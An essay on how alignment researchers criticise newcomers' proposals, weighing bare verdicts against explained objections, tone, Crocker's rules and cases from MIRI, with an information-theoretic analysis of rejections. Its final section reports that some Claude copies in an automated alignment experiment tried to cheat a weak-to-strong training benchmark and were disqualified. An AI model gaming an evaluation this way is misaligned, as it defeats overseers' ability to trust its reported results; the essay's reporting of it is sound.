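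Experts in the same thread also disagreed about which ideas were bad. johnswentworth's list of newcomers' bad ideas began with plans to train an AI to help with aligning AI, and he guessed that about three quarters of newcomers from machine learning start with one of these. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that they weren't bad ideas. He would tell a newcomer that they are "entire research topics unto themselves" and not yet ideas for how to solve alignment. At least this piece of expert judgement fit into a sentence that a beginner could use. A newcomer who heard it would know to pick a smaller problem within the topic, but might abandon the topic after hearing only "This won't work". Nicholas Kross, a commenter, had already learnt the same lesson at a conference from someone playing the part of johnswentworth, and had gone on to study the key problems in more depth.

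johnswentworth's own account also suggests what a critic can do when no such sentence comes to mind. If the evidence comes from close analogues, the critic can name one and say how sure they are. "This looks like X, and X failed" proves nothing, but the recipient can look up X and see whether the resemblance holds.

Short verdicts don't always work. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses the year that Thomas Kwa and a few other junior researchers spent at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, with Nate Soares as an occasional mentor. Some of the team's early proposals involved training an AI to have a property that would make it safe, and Soares saw that the AI might not learn the property well. He said that you could train Kwa to predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, and Kwa still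 wouldn't be able to beat grandmasters. The analogy states the flaw, that training towards a target doesn't guarantee reaching it, but Kwa found it unhelpful. Kwa also complained that Soares and Yudkowsky announce very surprising claims about alignment in the tone other people would use to say that grass is green, and don't really explain them.

Critics who struggle to put an objection into words have a fair excuse for a short verdict, particularly if they admit the difficulty. The verdict is less useful to the recipient, because it doesn't teach them to judge ideas for themselves. Someone who drops a doomed idea because of an expert's hunch may save years, but they did so by trusting the expert and are no better at judging their next idea.

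### Reasons and deference

The deference argument, by contrast, is that giving reasons makes learners dependent. Someone who gets a convincing objection to each of their ideas may never learn to look for objections. johnswentworth gives his trainees little feedback for this reason, but he made an exception for a few days of intensive feedback. The stated purpose was for each trainee to build a "John model", an imagined version of him that they could consult. He chose this framing to keep his views separate from theirs, and he thinks it worked. When he disagreed with one participant, the participant would reply that the John model had said the same, which implies that they had considered its opinion and rejected it. Jan Kulveit, another researcher in the thread, was warier of such exercises. He had the impression that too many people had trained an imagined Yudkowsky, which then pushed them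 to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts, and that this had probably harmed alignment research.

Radford Neal, a statistician, had a related worry about mentors. He pictured a newcomer who suggests idea A and hears that it won't work because of X, then suggests B and hears that it won't work because of Y, and so on until they reach a new idea, Q. The field may need Q, but it may instead need someone who can see that the objection to B is mistaken, and a newcomer used to accepting a mentor's dismissals is unlikely to be that person. johnswentworth replied that he wasn't proposing this, and that peers suit these exercises better because newcomers won't hesitate to question them.

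Neal is worried about the mentor's authority, not about giving reasons, although every dismissal in his example comes with one. He thinks newcomers find it easier to question a dismissal they read in a paper than one they hear from a mentor, even when both give the same reason. A mentor who gives only a verdict keeps that authority and leaves the newcomer no argument to check for mistakes.

A commenter called GeneSmith raised a version of the worry that does count against giving reasons. If some of the field's conventional wisdom is wrong, a researcher who has already heard a plausible explanation of the puzzle, from anyone, may be less likely to discover the error than one who comes to it fresh. But a bare verdict doesn't solve this problem, because a newcomer who accepts that an idea won't work has little reason to explore it, whether or not anyone explained why.

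So a mentor would have to withhold the verdict as well as the reason to protect a learner's independence, and johnswentworth largely does. If he says nothing about idea B, the trainee still has to work out whether B is any good, whereas saying "B won't work" would supply the conclusion he doesn't want trainees to take from him.

The deference argument does support one kind of unexplained verdict. A teacher who knows the flaw can say, "There's a hole in this. See if you can find it." The learner has something definite to look for and someone who can confirm the answer, much as in studies where learners struggle with a problem before being taught the solution. But the teacher has to have a real flaw in mind, make clear that this is an exercise, and come back afterwards. A stranger who writes "This won't work" under a post usually hasn't promised to do any of this.

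Even a mentor who comes back can say too little. In the conversation that Bird Concept and colleagues published, Kwa says that Soares talked to the MIRI team for about four hours a day, but only one week in six. Peter Barnett, another member, thinks the team often lost several months to work that Soares didn't see as promising, and that this was avoidable. He guesses that Soares didn't say which direction he wanted either because he was testing the team's research taste or because he thinks telling people what to do goes badly. Barnett himself thinks you can tell people to do things and "sometimes they will do them".

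The restraint doesn't seem to have made the team more independent of Soares. Kwa says that Soares looked distressed when he thought the team had misunderstood something, and that this taught them to voice less disagreement. Kwa wished for an earlier talk with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher from outside the project, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if the talk had come earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for easy discoveries to remain.

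Others remember the project differently. Soares, who had only skimmed the conversation, added that he had been reluctant to mentor anyone and had agreed to give the team a little of his time. Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, says he learnt more in six months there than at any other time in his life. He found Kwa's frustration at the lack of concrete problems odd, because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were trying to learn. This is some support for letting learners struggle, but the mentoring Gillen calls incredibly valuable consisted of Soares looking at their research, pointing out when it was going wrong and telling them how to avoid similar mistakes. These are a few people's memories of one unusual project, though its happiest and unhappiest members both valued being told what was wrong.

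### Reasons that may be dangerous to spread

Soares also withheld some of his reasoning to protect people outside the project. He wouldn't share most of his detailed models, according to Kwa in the conversation with Bird Concept and colleagues, because they were close to insights that could make AI more capable, and he thought the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Gillen found the secrecy basically reasonable. Kwa thought it went too far, since a team that was stuck probably had few dangerous ideas to leak and needed the guidance more. A real danger can outweigh one person's learning, but it can't justify many of the short verdicts that newcomers get. Telling someone that their reporter could answer at random, for example, doesn't help anyone build a more powerful AI. A critic who does have a dangerous reason can say so without revealing it, and a recipient who believes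 this will know that the critic has more than a hunch.

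## The case that missing reasons, not blunt tone, do the harm

Some defenders of bluntness think that tone is being blamed for harm caused by missing reasons, since a critic can be rude and still explain an objection fully, or be charming and explain nothing. They agree that newcomers are right to resent verdicts without reasons, but argue that politeness wouldn't help and might even make it harder for newcomers to find out what is wrong with their ideas.

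### Politeness as concealment

Zack M. Davis argues in *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* (2023) that politeness is largely a way of concealing information that somebody would prefer to keep hidden, which is why people distinguish an honest opinion from what someone says when "just being polite". He claims that ideally rational and honest reasoners would have no social graces, since they would never be worse off for knowing more. He doesn't recommend rudeness as a way of life, but he thinks people who try to imitate such reasoners will sometimes be rude.

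He illustrates this with a story Richard Feynman told about working on the first atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Niels Bohr was so famous that even eminent colleagues agreed with whatever he said. Bohr remembered Feynman, then very junior, as the only person at an earlier meeting who wasn't afraid of him, so before the next meeting he tried out some ideas on Feynman for making the bomb more efficient. Feynman told him that one wouldn't work, and that another was a little better but had a "damn fool idea in it". They argued for two hours before Bohr called in the others.

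Feynman was blunt with Bohr, but he also gave reasons. He recalls saying that the first idea wasn't efficient, followed by "Blah, blah, blah", which presumably stands for the physics, and their discussion lasted two hours, which would be hard to fill with "it won't work". Davis draws the looser moral that if a post looks lousy, readers should say so. A reader could follow that advice without giving any reasons, and Bohr would have learned little from a bare verdict. Feynman was also junior to Bohr, whose problem was that his rank frightened people out of disagreeing with him. A newcomer facing a well-known alignment researcher is more like the colleagues who kept saying yes to Bohr.

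A reviewer of Davis's essay doubted that ideal reasoners are a good model for human manners, since a person who wants to reason like one may need to stop and think more, which an ideal reasoner wouldn't need to do at all. The reviewer also noted that Feynman's bluntness improved Bohr's beliefs directly, while any benefit to Feynman's beliefs came indirectly, from getting closer to Bohr. Another reader objected that irritated people reason badly, so a rude critic can make a true claim harder to accept.

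Even if Davis is right that the trouble with politeness is that it conceals information, that doesn't justify leaving out reasons, which conceals information too. A critic who says only "This won't work" conceals more than one who says "I enjoyed this, but the reporter could answer at random".

### Crocker's rules

Some people ask for bluntness by declaring Crocker's rules, named after Lee Daniel Crocker. They tell others that they can skip the politeness, and accept responsibility for their own hurt feelings. The declaration doesn't entitle them to be rude to anyone else, and it isn't an invitation to insult them. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Crocker's Rules*, Crocker (1999) explained that he tried not to give offence, and complained only about people so fragile that they "stifle communication altogether".

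A LessWrong discussion, *Crocker's Rules*, gives a typical reason for declaring the rules. Alan has written some essays that get no votes, and he wants to know what is wrong with them. His friends know how much work he put in and are too polite to tell him the structure is clumsy. Alan would waive politeness to hear that. A friend who only said "they're bad" would be following the rules but wouldn't help him, because Alan already knew that from the missing votes.

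The blog post *I beg you to follow Crocker's Rules* (2026), which is about messages between software engineers, offers "this approach is wrong, here's why" as a model of directness, and that model includes a reason. But the post gives bluntness too much credit in some of its other examples. In one, a timid engineer writes that there might be an issue with the caching layer, while a direct one reports that the layer adds 400 milliseconds to cold requests and attaches the trace. The direct message is much more useful, mostly because of the measurement and the trace, which the timid engineer could have sent too. Some of the timid engineer's hedging is also worth keeping, since "I'm not totally sure" helps a colleague judge how much checking is left.

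A person who accepts Crocker's rules doesn't have to keep listening, either. In a comment on LWN's *Too many lords, not enough stewards* (2018), neilbrown compared such a person to a computer on a network, which should not crash or strike back, whatever it receives, but may still block a sender whose messages are repeatedly unhelpful. A critic who only ever sends "This won't work" is a good candidate for blocking. Most newcomers who post a proposal haven't declared Crocker's rules, so a critic can't assume they have waived anything.

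### Grace as a skill

A reply to Davis, posted on LessWrong in November 2025, argues that a lack of social grace is a lack of skill. Its author remembers asking someone why she cared about something as boring as horses. The question offended her and got no more information than a polite one would have. A person can therefore get better at both honesty and grace, rather than having to trade one for the other. The author guesses that at least 95% of the time there is a way to say something both honestly and gracefully, though people may not find it in the moment.

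A commenter answered that finding gracious wording takes work, often in advance. The author agreed that learning to do it takes effort, but compared grace to a foreign language, which a fluent speaker can use as easily as their own. If that is right, a practised critic can write "Nice idea, but the reporter could answer at random" almost as quickly as the blunt version. Tone would then be easier to fix than a missing reason, because fluency can't supply a counterexample that the critic hasn't found.

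The author and another commenter also discussed how to warn someone of danger. The author thought that "There's a car coming" was obviously better than the same warning with "moron" in it. The commenter replied that shouting "CAR!" was better than either. The commenter had once been a passenger when a car was coming and the driver, someone they respected, was texting. Politely trying to get the driver's attention didn't work, but shouting did. The driver felt pretty bad about it. The commenter and their wife now agree that a passenger who sees danger can shout and the driver won't take it personally, which amounts to Crocker's rules in the car.

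In that situation there is no time for softness or explanation. But "CAR!" names the danger, and a driver who looks up can see the rest. "You're driving badly!" is nearly as quick to shout and much less useful. Someone who hears "This won't work" about an alignment proposal can't see the flaw at a glance, and they rarely have to react within seconds. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is a researcher about to start an expensive experiment, and even then a critic has time to name the flaw, such as "It can answer at random!"

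### What tone might add to the harm

Almost everyone in these debates would agree that critics should give reasons when they can, but they hold roughly three positions on whether tone also matters.

One view is that critique does harm only when it leaves out the reasons. Someone who is given the counterexample has what they need to fix or drop the idea, and the tone affects only their comfort. If so, people should learn as much from a harsh objection as from a gentle one that gives the same reasons.

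Others think tone and content can't be separated. Someone who hears that two years of their work rest on a mistake loses standing however kindly the critic puts it, which fits Wei Dai's account of offence. Crocker seems to have had this in mind when he asked what anyone could do about people who are offended by "the simple honest content of the message". On this view, a gentle rejection with full reasons should hurt about as much as a blunt one, unless it is so gentle that the recipient misses the point.

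It is also possible that tone does harm by stopping people from asking for reasons. A recipient who has just been made to feel stupid is unlikely to ask "What fails?" Suppose that a critic gives a reason unprompted with probability g, that recipients who don't get one ask with probability a, and that the critic answers with probability r. The chance that a recipient ends up with a reason is

g + (1 − g) × a × r

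Suppose, for illustration, that critics give a reason at the start 20% of the time, recipients who don't get one ask for it 70% of the time, and those who ask get one 80% of the time. About 65% of recipients then get a reason. If a harsh tone reduces the chance of asking to 10%, only about 26% do. If critics always give the reason at the start, discouraging recipients from asking makes no difference, at least until they have a second question.

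### Kwa's year at MIRI

Thomas Kwa's account of working with Nate Soares at MIRI, in the conversation that Bird Concept and colleagues published, gives some support to each position. Kwa complained that Soares stated surprising claims as if they were obvious. This complaint belongs in the blunt, unexplained cell of the tone and explanation table. It is mainly about missing reasons, but the tone did some damage too. When an expert says something in the voice people use for "grass is green", listeners may conclude that everyone else already knows why it is true and be embarrassed to ask.

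Soares's chess analogy contained a reason, so it counts as explained criticism, but it still didn't help Kwa. Kwa could in principle have asked what Soares meant, but Soares's visible distress at misunderstandings made the team reluctant to disagree. Kwa disagreed with many parts of Soares's worldview and guessed that Soares could have persuaded him on about a third of them. He was too afraid to raise them all, and expected that if he did, Soares would stop talking to him out of despair.

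This is good evidence that a critic's manner can keep people from hearing their reasons. Kwa missed arguments that he thinks would have changed his mind. Soares presumably missed some objections too, and a few of them may have been right. But distress is hard to place in the table because the tone scale is about wording. A distressed critic can choose gentle words and still make people dread the next question.

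Kwa also lost a few months after one of the gentler exchanges. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, he asked Soares what research Soares would approve of outside the project's main direction. They thought of two topics: getting an AI system with understandable inner workings to solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and studying how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on these on and off without much progress, then went back for advice. Soares explained that he wasn't very excited about either topic and didn't see the relevance, but that he could imagine them "not being totally useless" if Kwa felt excited by them.

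Soares remembers being clearer. In his version, Kwa asked whether a project would work, and Soares, who thought it was fake, said he didn't see how, but that Kwa should go ahead if it felt like a way to learn something. In both versions, Soares was gentle and gave little or no reason for his doubts. Davis warns about this kind of politeness, although Soares may only have been trying to let Kwa follow his own curiosity. A blunt explanation of why the topics had nothing to do with the main problem might have saved Kwa those few months.

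Buck Shlegeris, the outside critic whose objections would have made Kwa leave sooner, clearly explained his reasons. Kwa doesn't describe Shlegeris's tone. Good reasons may matter so much more than tone that people hardly notice it, or Shlegeris may just have been pleasant. The objections also came near the end of the year, when Kwa was already disappointed with the project and probably found them easier to accept.

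Peter Barnett, Kwa's teammate, wrote more about tone in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*, a set of comments that LessWrong's moderators moved out of the original conversation. He says Soares sometimes answered a question with a rant that made the person feel dumb for asking, and often seemed to answer the dumbest version of the question. He says standing up to this took a lot of fortitude, and eventually "one can just kind of give up". Barnett admits that many of the team's questions probably were confused, which he would expect in research partly meant to find out which questions make sense. But he thinks Soares could have given "basically the exact same feedback" without making anyone feel bad.

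If Barnett is right, tone and content can be separated, at least in this case. He doesn't think the tone stopped him from learning. He says he is now much better at thinking about alignment, and can imagine what Soares would say about a proposal and see why it will fail. He would probably join the project again, though he thinks better communication could have made it more efficient.

### Turner's conversation with Soares

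Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, talked with Soares for about an hour and a half in July 2022. According to his comments in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*, the conversation killed his excitement for engaging with people around MIRI and "punctured" his excitement for alignment theory. It was worse because he had admired Soares, and he would give up a tenth of his liquid wealth to erase the conversation from his life.

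Turner reports, from his notes and emails, that Soares repeatedly said he hadn't yet ruled out some uncharitable explanation of how Turner was reasoning. According to Turner, Soares justified this by saying his more polite statements weren't getting through. Soares thinks an onlooker would have described him as visibly frustrated, with a raised voice, and "mean in various of his replies". He later told Turner he regretted both the conversation and not having warned Turner about his style.

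A commenter suggested that the real problem with stating surprising claims and refusing to elaborate is that beliefs need arguments and evidence, and that it was a mistake to focus on people's bad experiences. Turner replied that bad experiences are relevant because they make people less happy and productive, whether or not the critic is right. He added that unexplained claims weren't the main problem in his own conversation, so it belongs in a harsh row below the table's blunt one. His account is hard to reconcile with the view that only missing reasons matter.

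The case also shows why tone can be hard to separate from content. "You're reasoning badly" is insulting, but it may be exactly the critic's objection. Another commenter argued that getting to the root of a disagreement requires being able to tell someone that they are making the same error throughout. This seems right, but the critic can say what the error is. "You keep assuming that varied answers are honest ones" still criticizes someone's reasoning, but unlike a vague hint about how they think, it gives them something to check.

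Soares says he was frustrated in this conversation but despaired in his meetings with Kwa's team. He imagines an onlooker at those meetings describing him as sad, quiet, struggling for words and given to "annoying parables", as if he didn't expect any of it to work. He suspects that talking to someone who despairs of the conversation affects some people badly. One participant pointed out that some academics can think a colleague's work is hopeless, say so, and leave the colleague feeling respected. Soares replied that this requires the critic to hope that the conversation, at least, will be productive. If so, a critic who has lost that hope may be unable to sound respectful without pretending.

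Other critics deliver bad news cheerfully. A participant recalled a first one-to-one conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who quickly helped them see how misplaced their optimism about their own project was. They described the conversation as "jovial and pleasant" and remember it fondly. The criticism was gentle and explained, and it counts against the claim that strong criticism must hurt however the critic puts it.

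To make these conversations easier, Soares wrote a handbook on communicating with him, which lists his typical failures and offers alternative ways to talk. In the conversations where he tried it, nobody asked for any of the alternatives. He had more success lying on the floor in a funny hat while the other person stood, which let him make the same objections while looking much less dangerous to contradict.

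Turner wanted people to be warned before they talked to Soares about research, and said that with a warning he would probably have declined or left early. He had never agreed to go without politeness, as people do under Crocker's rules. A commenter thought it unfair to ask only blunt people for warnings, since polite people don't warn anyone that their objections to tone might silence somebody's view. Soares doubted that warnings do much in practice. He also didn't accept that he had broken the community's norms, because he thought people from different conversational cultures each break rules the other considers basic. He did accept more of the responsibility because he was senior.

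The conversation also seems to have been a poor way to exchange ideas. Turner says he would be more open to Soares's views if Soares had behaved differently, and he suspects that Soares still doesn't understand what Turner was trying to explain. An objection with sound reasons can still fail because the recipient stops wanting to hear it.

People with strong feelings are the most likely to write such accounts, and most of these are about one man. One participant who had talked to a range of current and former MIRI employees said that a non-trivial fraction had got on basically fine with Soares. Another found Soares about as respectful as Kwa. A commenter argued that Soares communicates well, and only seems not to when his ideas are wrong. These reports can't show how often a harsh tone drives people away, and they can't separate the effect of Soares's tone from that of his seniority or the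 difficulty of the research. But a single case is enough to refute the claim that tone never does harm. If Turner's account is accurate, tone can do harm even when missing reasons aren't the main problem, and if Kwa's is, a critic's manner can keep people from asking for reasons. It would take experiments to find out how common and how large these effects are.

### An economist who left

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, described a different problem in a Twitter argument about how LessWrong treats outside researchers. In the field's early days, an economist published a paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. His theory had the form "if x, then y", where y was a property of alignment, but commenters kept telling him that x was false. He asked Hadfield-Menell what the point of engaging there was, and as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, he never worked on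 alignment again.

The commenters gave a reason, so the case belongs in the explained column, and probably in the blunt row or below it, since Hadfield-Menell says they hounded the economist. Their reason was no use to him because he hadn't claimed that x was true. Theorists often study simplified assumptions to see what follows from them. Someone might write a paper on what honest reporting would require if reporters couldn't answer at random. "Fails: the reporter can answer at random" would be an explained objection, but it would miss the point of the paper. The critic could learn more by asking what the assumption was for. Habryka replied that a result isn't very valuable if its assumption is very unlikely to hold. That is a fair objection, but it is different from saying that the theory is wrong.

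Habryka also doubted that the story was representative. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't name the economist, so nobody else could read the original comments, and the story remains a second-hand account from someone who sympathised with the economist. Hadfield-Menell then described his own experience with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical framework in which a machine is uncertain what a person wants and has to work it out with their help. He says that for years people from the LessWrong community came to his lab or approached him at conferences to argue that the framework didn't solve alignment. He had never said it did, and thought of it as a language for analysing possible solutions.

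Habryka pointed out that LessWrong had more than a hundred posts and at least five hundred comments about the framework. He thought critics were reasonably responding to Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, who made stronger claims for the framework in public. Habryka and Hadfield-Menell could both be right, because Hadfield-Menell may learn nothing about his paper from a careful, sound objection to what Russell said.

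Hadfield-Menell says the people who argued with him were typically wonderful, so rudeness doesn't seem to have been the main problem. They also gave him plenty of reasons, but he found the arguments exhausting because they were about something he hadn't claimed. He never posted about the framework on LessWrong, where he expected more such arguments.

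## How much a bare verdict tells the person who receives it

Even a critic who misreads a proposal can teach its author something by giving a reason. Hadfield-Menell could tell from the arguments he kept hearing that people thought he had claimed more than he had. Someone who hears only "This won't work" learns that the critic rejected the idea, which they could have guessed before asking because most first proposals fail. Information theory can quantify how little they learn.

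### The surprisal of a rejection

The surprisal of a message is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the recipient assigned to the message before it arrived. A message the recipient was certain would come has a surprisal of zero. The result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of one bit, and each further halving of p adds another bit.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A stranger sends a proposal to a critic whose habits they know. One proposal in ten is sound. The critic rejects 95% of the unsound ones and also 50% of the sound ones, perhaps because beginners explain good ideas badly. Out of 1,000 proposals, the critic therefore rejects 855 of the 900 unsound ones and 50 of the 100 sound ones, which makes 905 in all. A rejection has a probability of 0.905, and its surprisal is

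−log₂ 0.905 ≈ 0.14 bits

Of the 905 rejected proposals, 50 are sound, so the rejection lowers the chance that the stranger's idea is sound from 10% to about 5.5%. An acceptance would have been much more informative. It has a probability of 0.095, or a surprisal of 3.4 bits, and would have raised the chance to about 53%.

If the critic also names the flaw, and the stranger had thought eight flaws equally likely, the name adds −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The explained objection then carries 3.14 bits, about 22 times as much as the bare verdict.

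The 3-bit figure depends on what the recipient already suspected. If they had thought there was a 50% chance that the reporter could answer at random, learning that it can would add only one bit.

A reason can also be wrong. The idea is sound in 50 of the 905 rejections, so any fatal flaw the critic names in those cases is a mistake. A recipient who is given a reason can check it to try to tell those 50 from the other 855, which a bare verdict doesn't allow. Suppose they recognise a mistaken reason 80% of the time and wrongly dismiss a correct one 10% of the time. The chance that the idea is sound then drops to 1.3% if the reason holds up when they check it, and rises to 32% if it seems mistaken. Since 32% is still less than even, a newcomer who thinks they have refuted the critic should probably get a second opinion, but they have much better grounds for continuing than someone who only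 dislikes the verdict.

### Stopping a project and choosing the next one

A verdict's surprisal in bits doesn't measure its usefulness. A critic who tossed a coin for each proposal would give verdicts with one bit of surprisal, about seven times as much as the critic above, but nobody would learn anything about the proposals. A verdict with very little surprisal can be useful because it may change a decision.

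The stranger may be about to spend two years on the idea. That makes sense if the chance of success times the value of success is greater than the value of those two years. At a 10% chance, before the rejection, a sound idea has to be worth more than 10 times as much as the two years, and at 5.5%, after the rejection, more than 18 times as much. If the stranger thinks it would be worth 15 times as much, they should drop the project because of the 0.14-bit rejection, which saves them two years. If they think it would be worth 30 times as much, they should carry on despite the rejection. If they think it would be worth only 5 times as much, the project wasn't worth starting even before the rejection.

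How much a rejection should change someone's mind depends on the critic's reliability and on how promising the idea looked beforehand. The table compares the critic above with one who wrongly rejects only 5% of sound ideas and one who rejects everything.

| What the critic rejects | Chance the idea is sound, before | Surprisal of a rejection | Chance the idea is sound, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of unsound ideas, 50% of sound ones | 10% | 0.14 bits | 5.5% |
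| 95% of unsound ideas, 50% of sound ones | 50% | 0.46 bits | 34% |
| 95% of unsound ideas, 5% of sound ones | 10% | 0.22 bits | 0.6% |
| 95% of unsound ideas, 5% of sound ones | 50% | 1 bit | 5% |
| Everything | 10% | 0 bits | 10% |
| Everything | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

The more reliable critic's rejection of an ordinary first proposal is hardly more surprising than the first critic's, at 0.22 bits against 0.14. But after that rejection, going on is justified only if the idea, if sound, would be worth at least 172 times what it takes to pursue. So the complaint that bare verdicts carry little information is correct about surprisal, but it doesn't follow that people should ignore them. A newcomer who knows that a critic is this reliable should nearly always drop a rejected idea, but should often keep going with a promising idea that a mediocre critic has rejected.

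A newcomer rarely knows which critic they have. The best critic in the table rejects 86% of ordinary first proposals and the worst rejects 100%, so they look much alike by their verdicts alone. Someone who watched the best critic judge ten proposals would see ten rejections about 22% of the time. A sound reason gives evidence of reliability sooner, because the recipient can check it after a single proposal.

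A bare verdict that justifies stopping work on one idea doesn't help with the next. Each of the stranger's later proposals still has a 10% chance of being sound. If the critic names the flaw and the stranger then discards every new idea that has it, their chances improve, but by less than the reason's 3 bits might suggest. With eight equally common flaws, each accounts for 11.25 of every 100 ideas, so discarding the ideas with one flaw leaves 10 sound ideas in 88.75, or 11.3%. Being able to recognise four of the flaws raises the chance to 18%, and recognising seven raises it to 47%.

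People's mistakes are usually less random than this. If half of this person's ideas failed for the same reason, say because they kept proposing rewards that a dishonest reporter could also earn, learning to spot that flaw would double their chance of success from 10% to 20%. Newcomers tend to start from the same few ideas, so repeated mistakes of this kind are probably common. The calculation assumes that someone who has heard a reason once can recognise the flaw in a different proposal, which classroom studies of explanation could test.

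### People who gave up after one verdict

Many recipients treat a rejection as conclusive. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) describes a few people who gave up on AI safety after two training programmes, SERI MATS and REMIX, turned them down. Chan, an alignment researcher, had also met "far too many" people who were too scared to apply for any technical research job after one bad conversation with a top researcher at a conference.

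Chan had received a verdict like this himself. At a workshop in 2015, the organiser told him that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. The organiser may have had grounds, since Chan had deliberately avoided mathematics and science at school. But by 2023 he was working on the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, and in the previous year he had helped with at least five papers he was proud of.

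These were judgements of people, who can improve with practice in a way that an idea can't, but some of Chan's explanations apply to both. He points out that people often fall back on base rates when pressed for an opinion, so "you probably won't be a great researcher" may be a remark about newcomers in general. If one newcomer in twenty becomes a great researcher, a critic can say this to all of them and be right 95% of the time. A critic who answers every proposal with "This won't work" because most proposals fail is doing the same thing, and belongs in the bottom rows of the table. The recipient may mistake the base rate for an expert's assessment of their own idea.

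Chan also warns that a critic may reject an idea because its author explained it badly. That author should rewrite the proposal, while one whose idea is unworkable should drop it. A critic might say "This won't work" in either case, so the author can't tell whether to rewrite the proposal or drop it. Even a comment as short as "I couldn't follow your second step" would show that the explanation needs work.

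To show how noisy first impressions are, an anonymous senior researcher sent Chan ratings of 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all of whom already cared about AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each person had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, so the first impressions were about right overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory and didn't take the numbers too seriously. If they are roughly right, the researcher knew how promising junior people tend to be on average, but couldn't tell from one meeting who would be an exception.

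Judgements of written work vary too. A paper on adversarial training from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, got scores of 3, 5 and 9 from its first three reviewers. An author who had seen only the 3 would have had a very different idea of the paper from one who had seen only the 9.

Most of the stories in the post come from people who did well in the end. Someone who rightly changed careers because of a rejection would have had little reason to write to Chan. His evidence still suggests that a single negative verdict is rarely enough to justify giving up a career, but it doesn't show that most negative verdicts are wrong.

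People may overreact to a rejection partly because it comes without a reason and they supply one themselves. Chan advises against assuming every time that "the reason is because I'm bad". A programme may have run out of places, and he has heard of a very qualified candidate who was rejected because of a clerical error and later hired by the same employer. A reader who reviewed the post in late 2024 thought the problem had grown, since more people wanted to join the field while mentors had less time to assess them and relied more on rules of thumb.

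### A common bad idea

Some verdicts cover a whole class of ideas. Plans to train an AI to help align AI topped johnswentworth's 2022 list of newcomers' bad ideas. These included training one AI to interpret another's internals, to point out problems in another's plan, or to help design an aligned AI. The list also included training an AI on human feedback and fixing problems as they appear until they go away. People with a background in theory tended to reinvent something like Hadfield-Menell's framework, which johnswentworth admitted had been his own first bad idea.

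The post didn't explain what was wrong with any of the proposals. Chris_Leong, a commenter, asked why they were bad. He guessed that the AI assistants in the first one might be misaligned themselves, or might need a complete model of human values to be useful. Another reader referred him to a series of rough essays by johnswentworth, which covered some of the ideas.

Evan Hubinger objected that these were whole research topics, not bad ideas. He agreed that nobody knew how to make any of them work yet, but thought they were all reasonable directions for someone who wanted to study the open problems involved. The label "bad idea" was also ambiguous. It could mean that a plan won't solve alignment by itself, that it is a poor first project, or that nobody should work on it. Hubinger could accept the first meaning and reject the last, but a newcomer who saw only the label wouldn't know which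 one was meant.

A bare verdict could also affect whether the person who received it got funding. Davidmanheim, another commenter, said that nearly anyone promising and willing to learn could already get funding for a few months of study, but that people interested only in an idea on johnswentworth's list wouldn't get funded "unless they have a really great argument". Such an argument is hard to write when nobody has stated the objection it has to answer.

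johnswentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) supplied the missing reason some months later, and it was neither of Chris_Leong's guesses. He compares the people who would use such an AI to the client in a comedy sketch, who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't understand the subject well enough to ask for something possible. For the same reason, the client can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud, which in the case of AI means that people can't tell which behaviour to reward. Worst of all, the client doesn't notice when the work has gone wrong, so there is nothing to prompt another attempt. Making the AI more capable or more honest does little about any of this. His remedy is for the people in charge to learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial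 knowledge would help.

Readers could now argue with him. One later reviewer replied that checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with it, so people might benefit from an AI's research even if they couldn't have done it themselves. The reviewer thought this might work for a very cautious laboratory, but that a reckless one would probably ask its AI for advice and then carry out a reckless plan.

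### What laboratories did with it

By 2026, automating alignment research had become a large part of how leading laboratories hope to align their systems. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because automated research could help solve alignment. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. He reports that Anthropic's Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the reading of transcripts for bad behaviour.

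*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes several Google DeepMind projects that resemble items on johnswentworth's list. Their oversight team works mostly on debate, in which one AI tries to expose the flaws in another's argument. Other researchers there built agents that report how a training technique has changed a model's behaviour, and several alignment projects have already used them. Both uses of AI are narrower than handing over the whole problem, and Shah and Farquhar's team does plenty of other work.

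Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes experiments in which a weak model trained a stronger one, with the aim of getting the strong model as close as possible to its best performance. Two human researchers spent seven days on this and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's best. Nine copies of Claude then proposed ideas and ran their own experiments, reaching 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried the most effective method on a production model, it made no statistically significant difference. Some of the copies had also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught such tricks and disqualified the entries.

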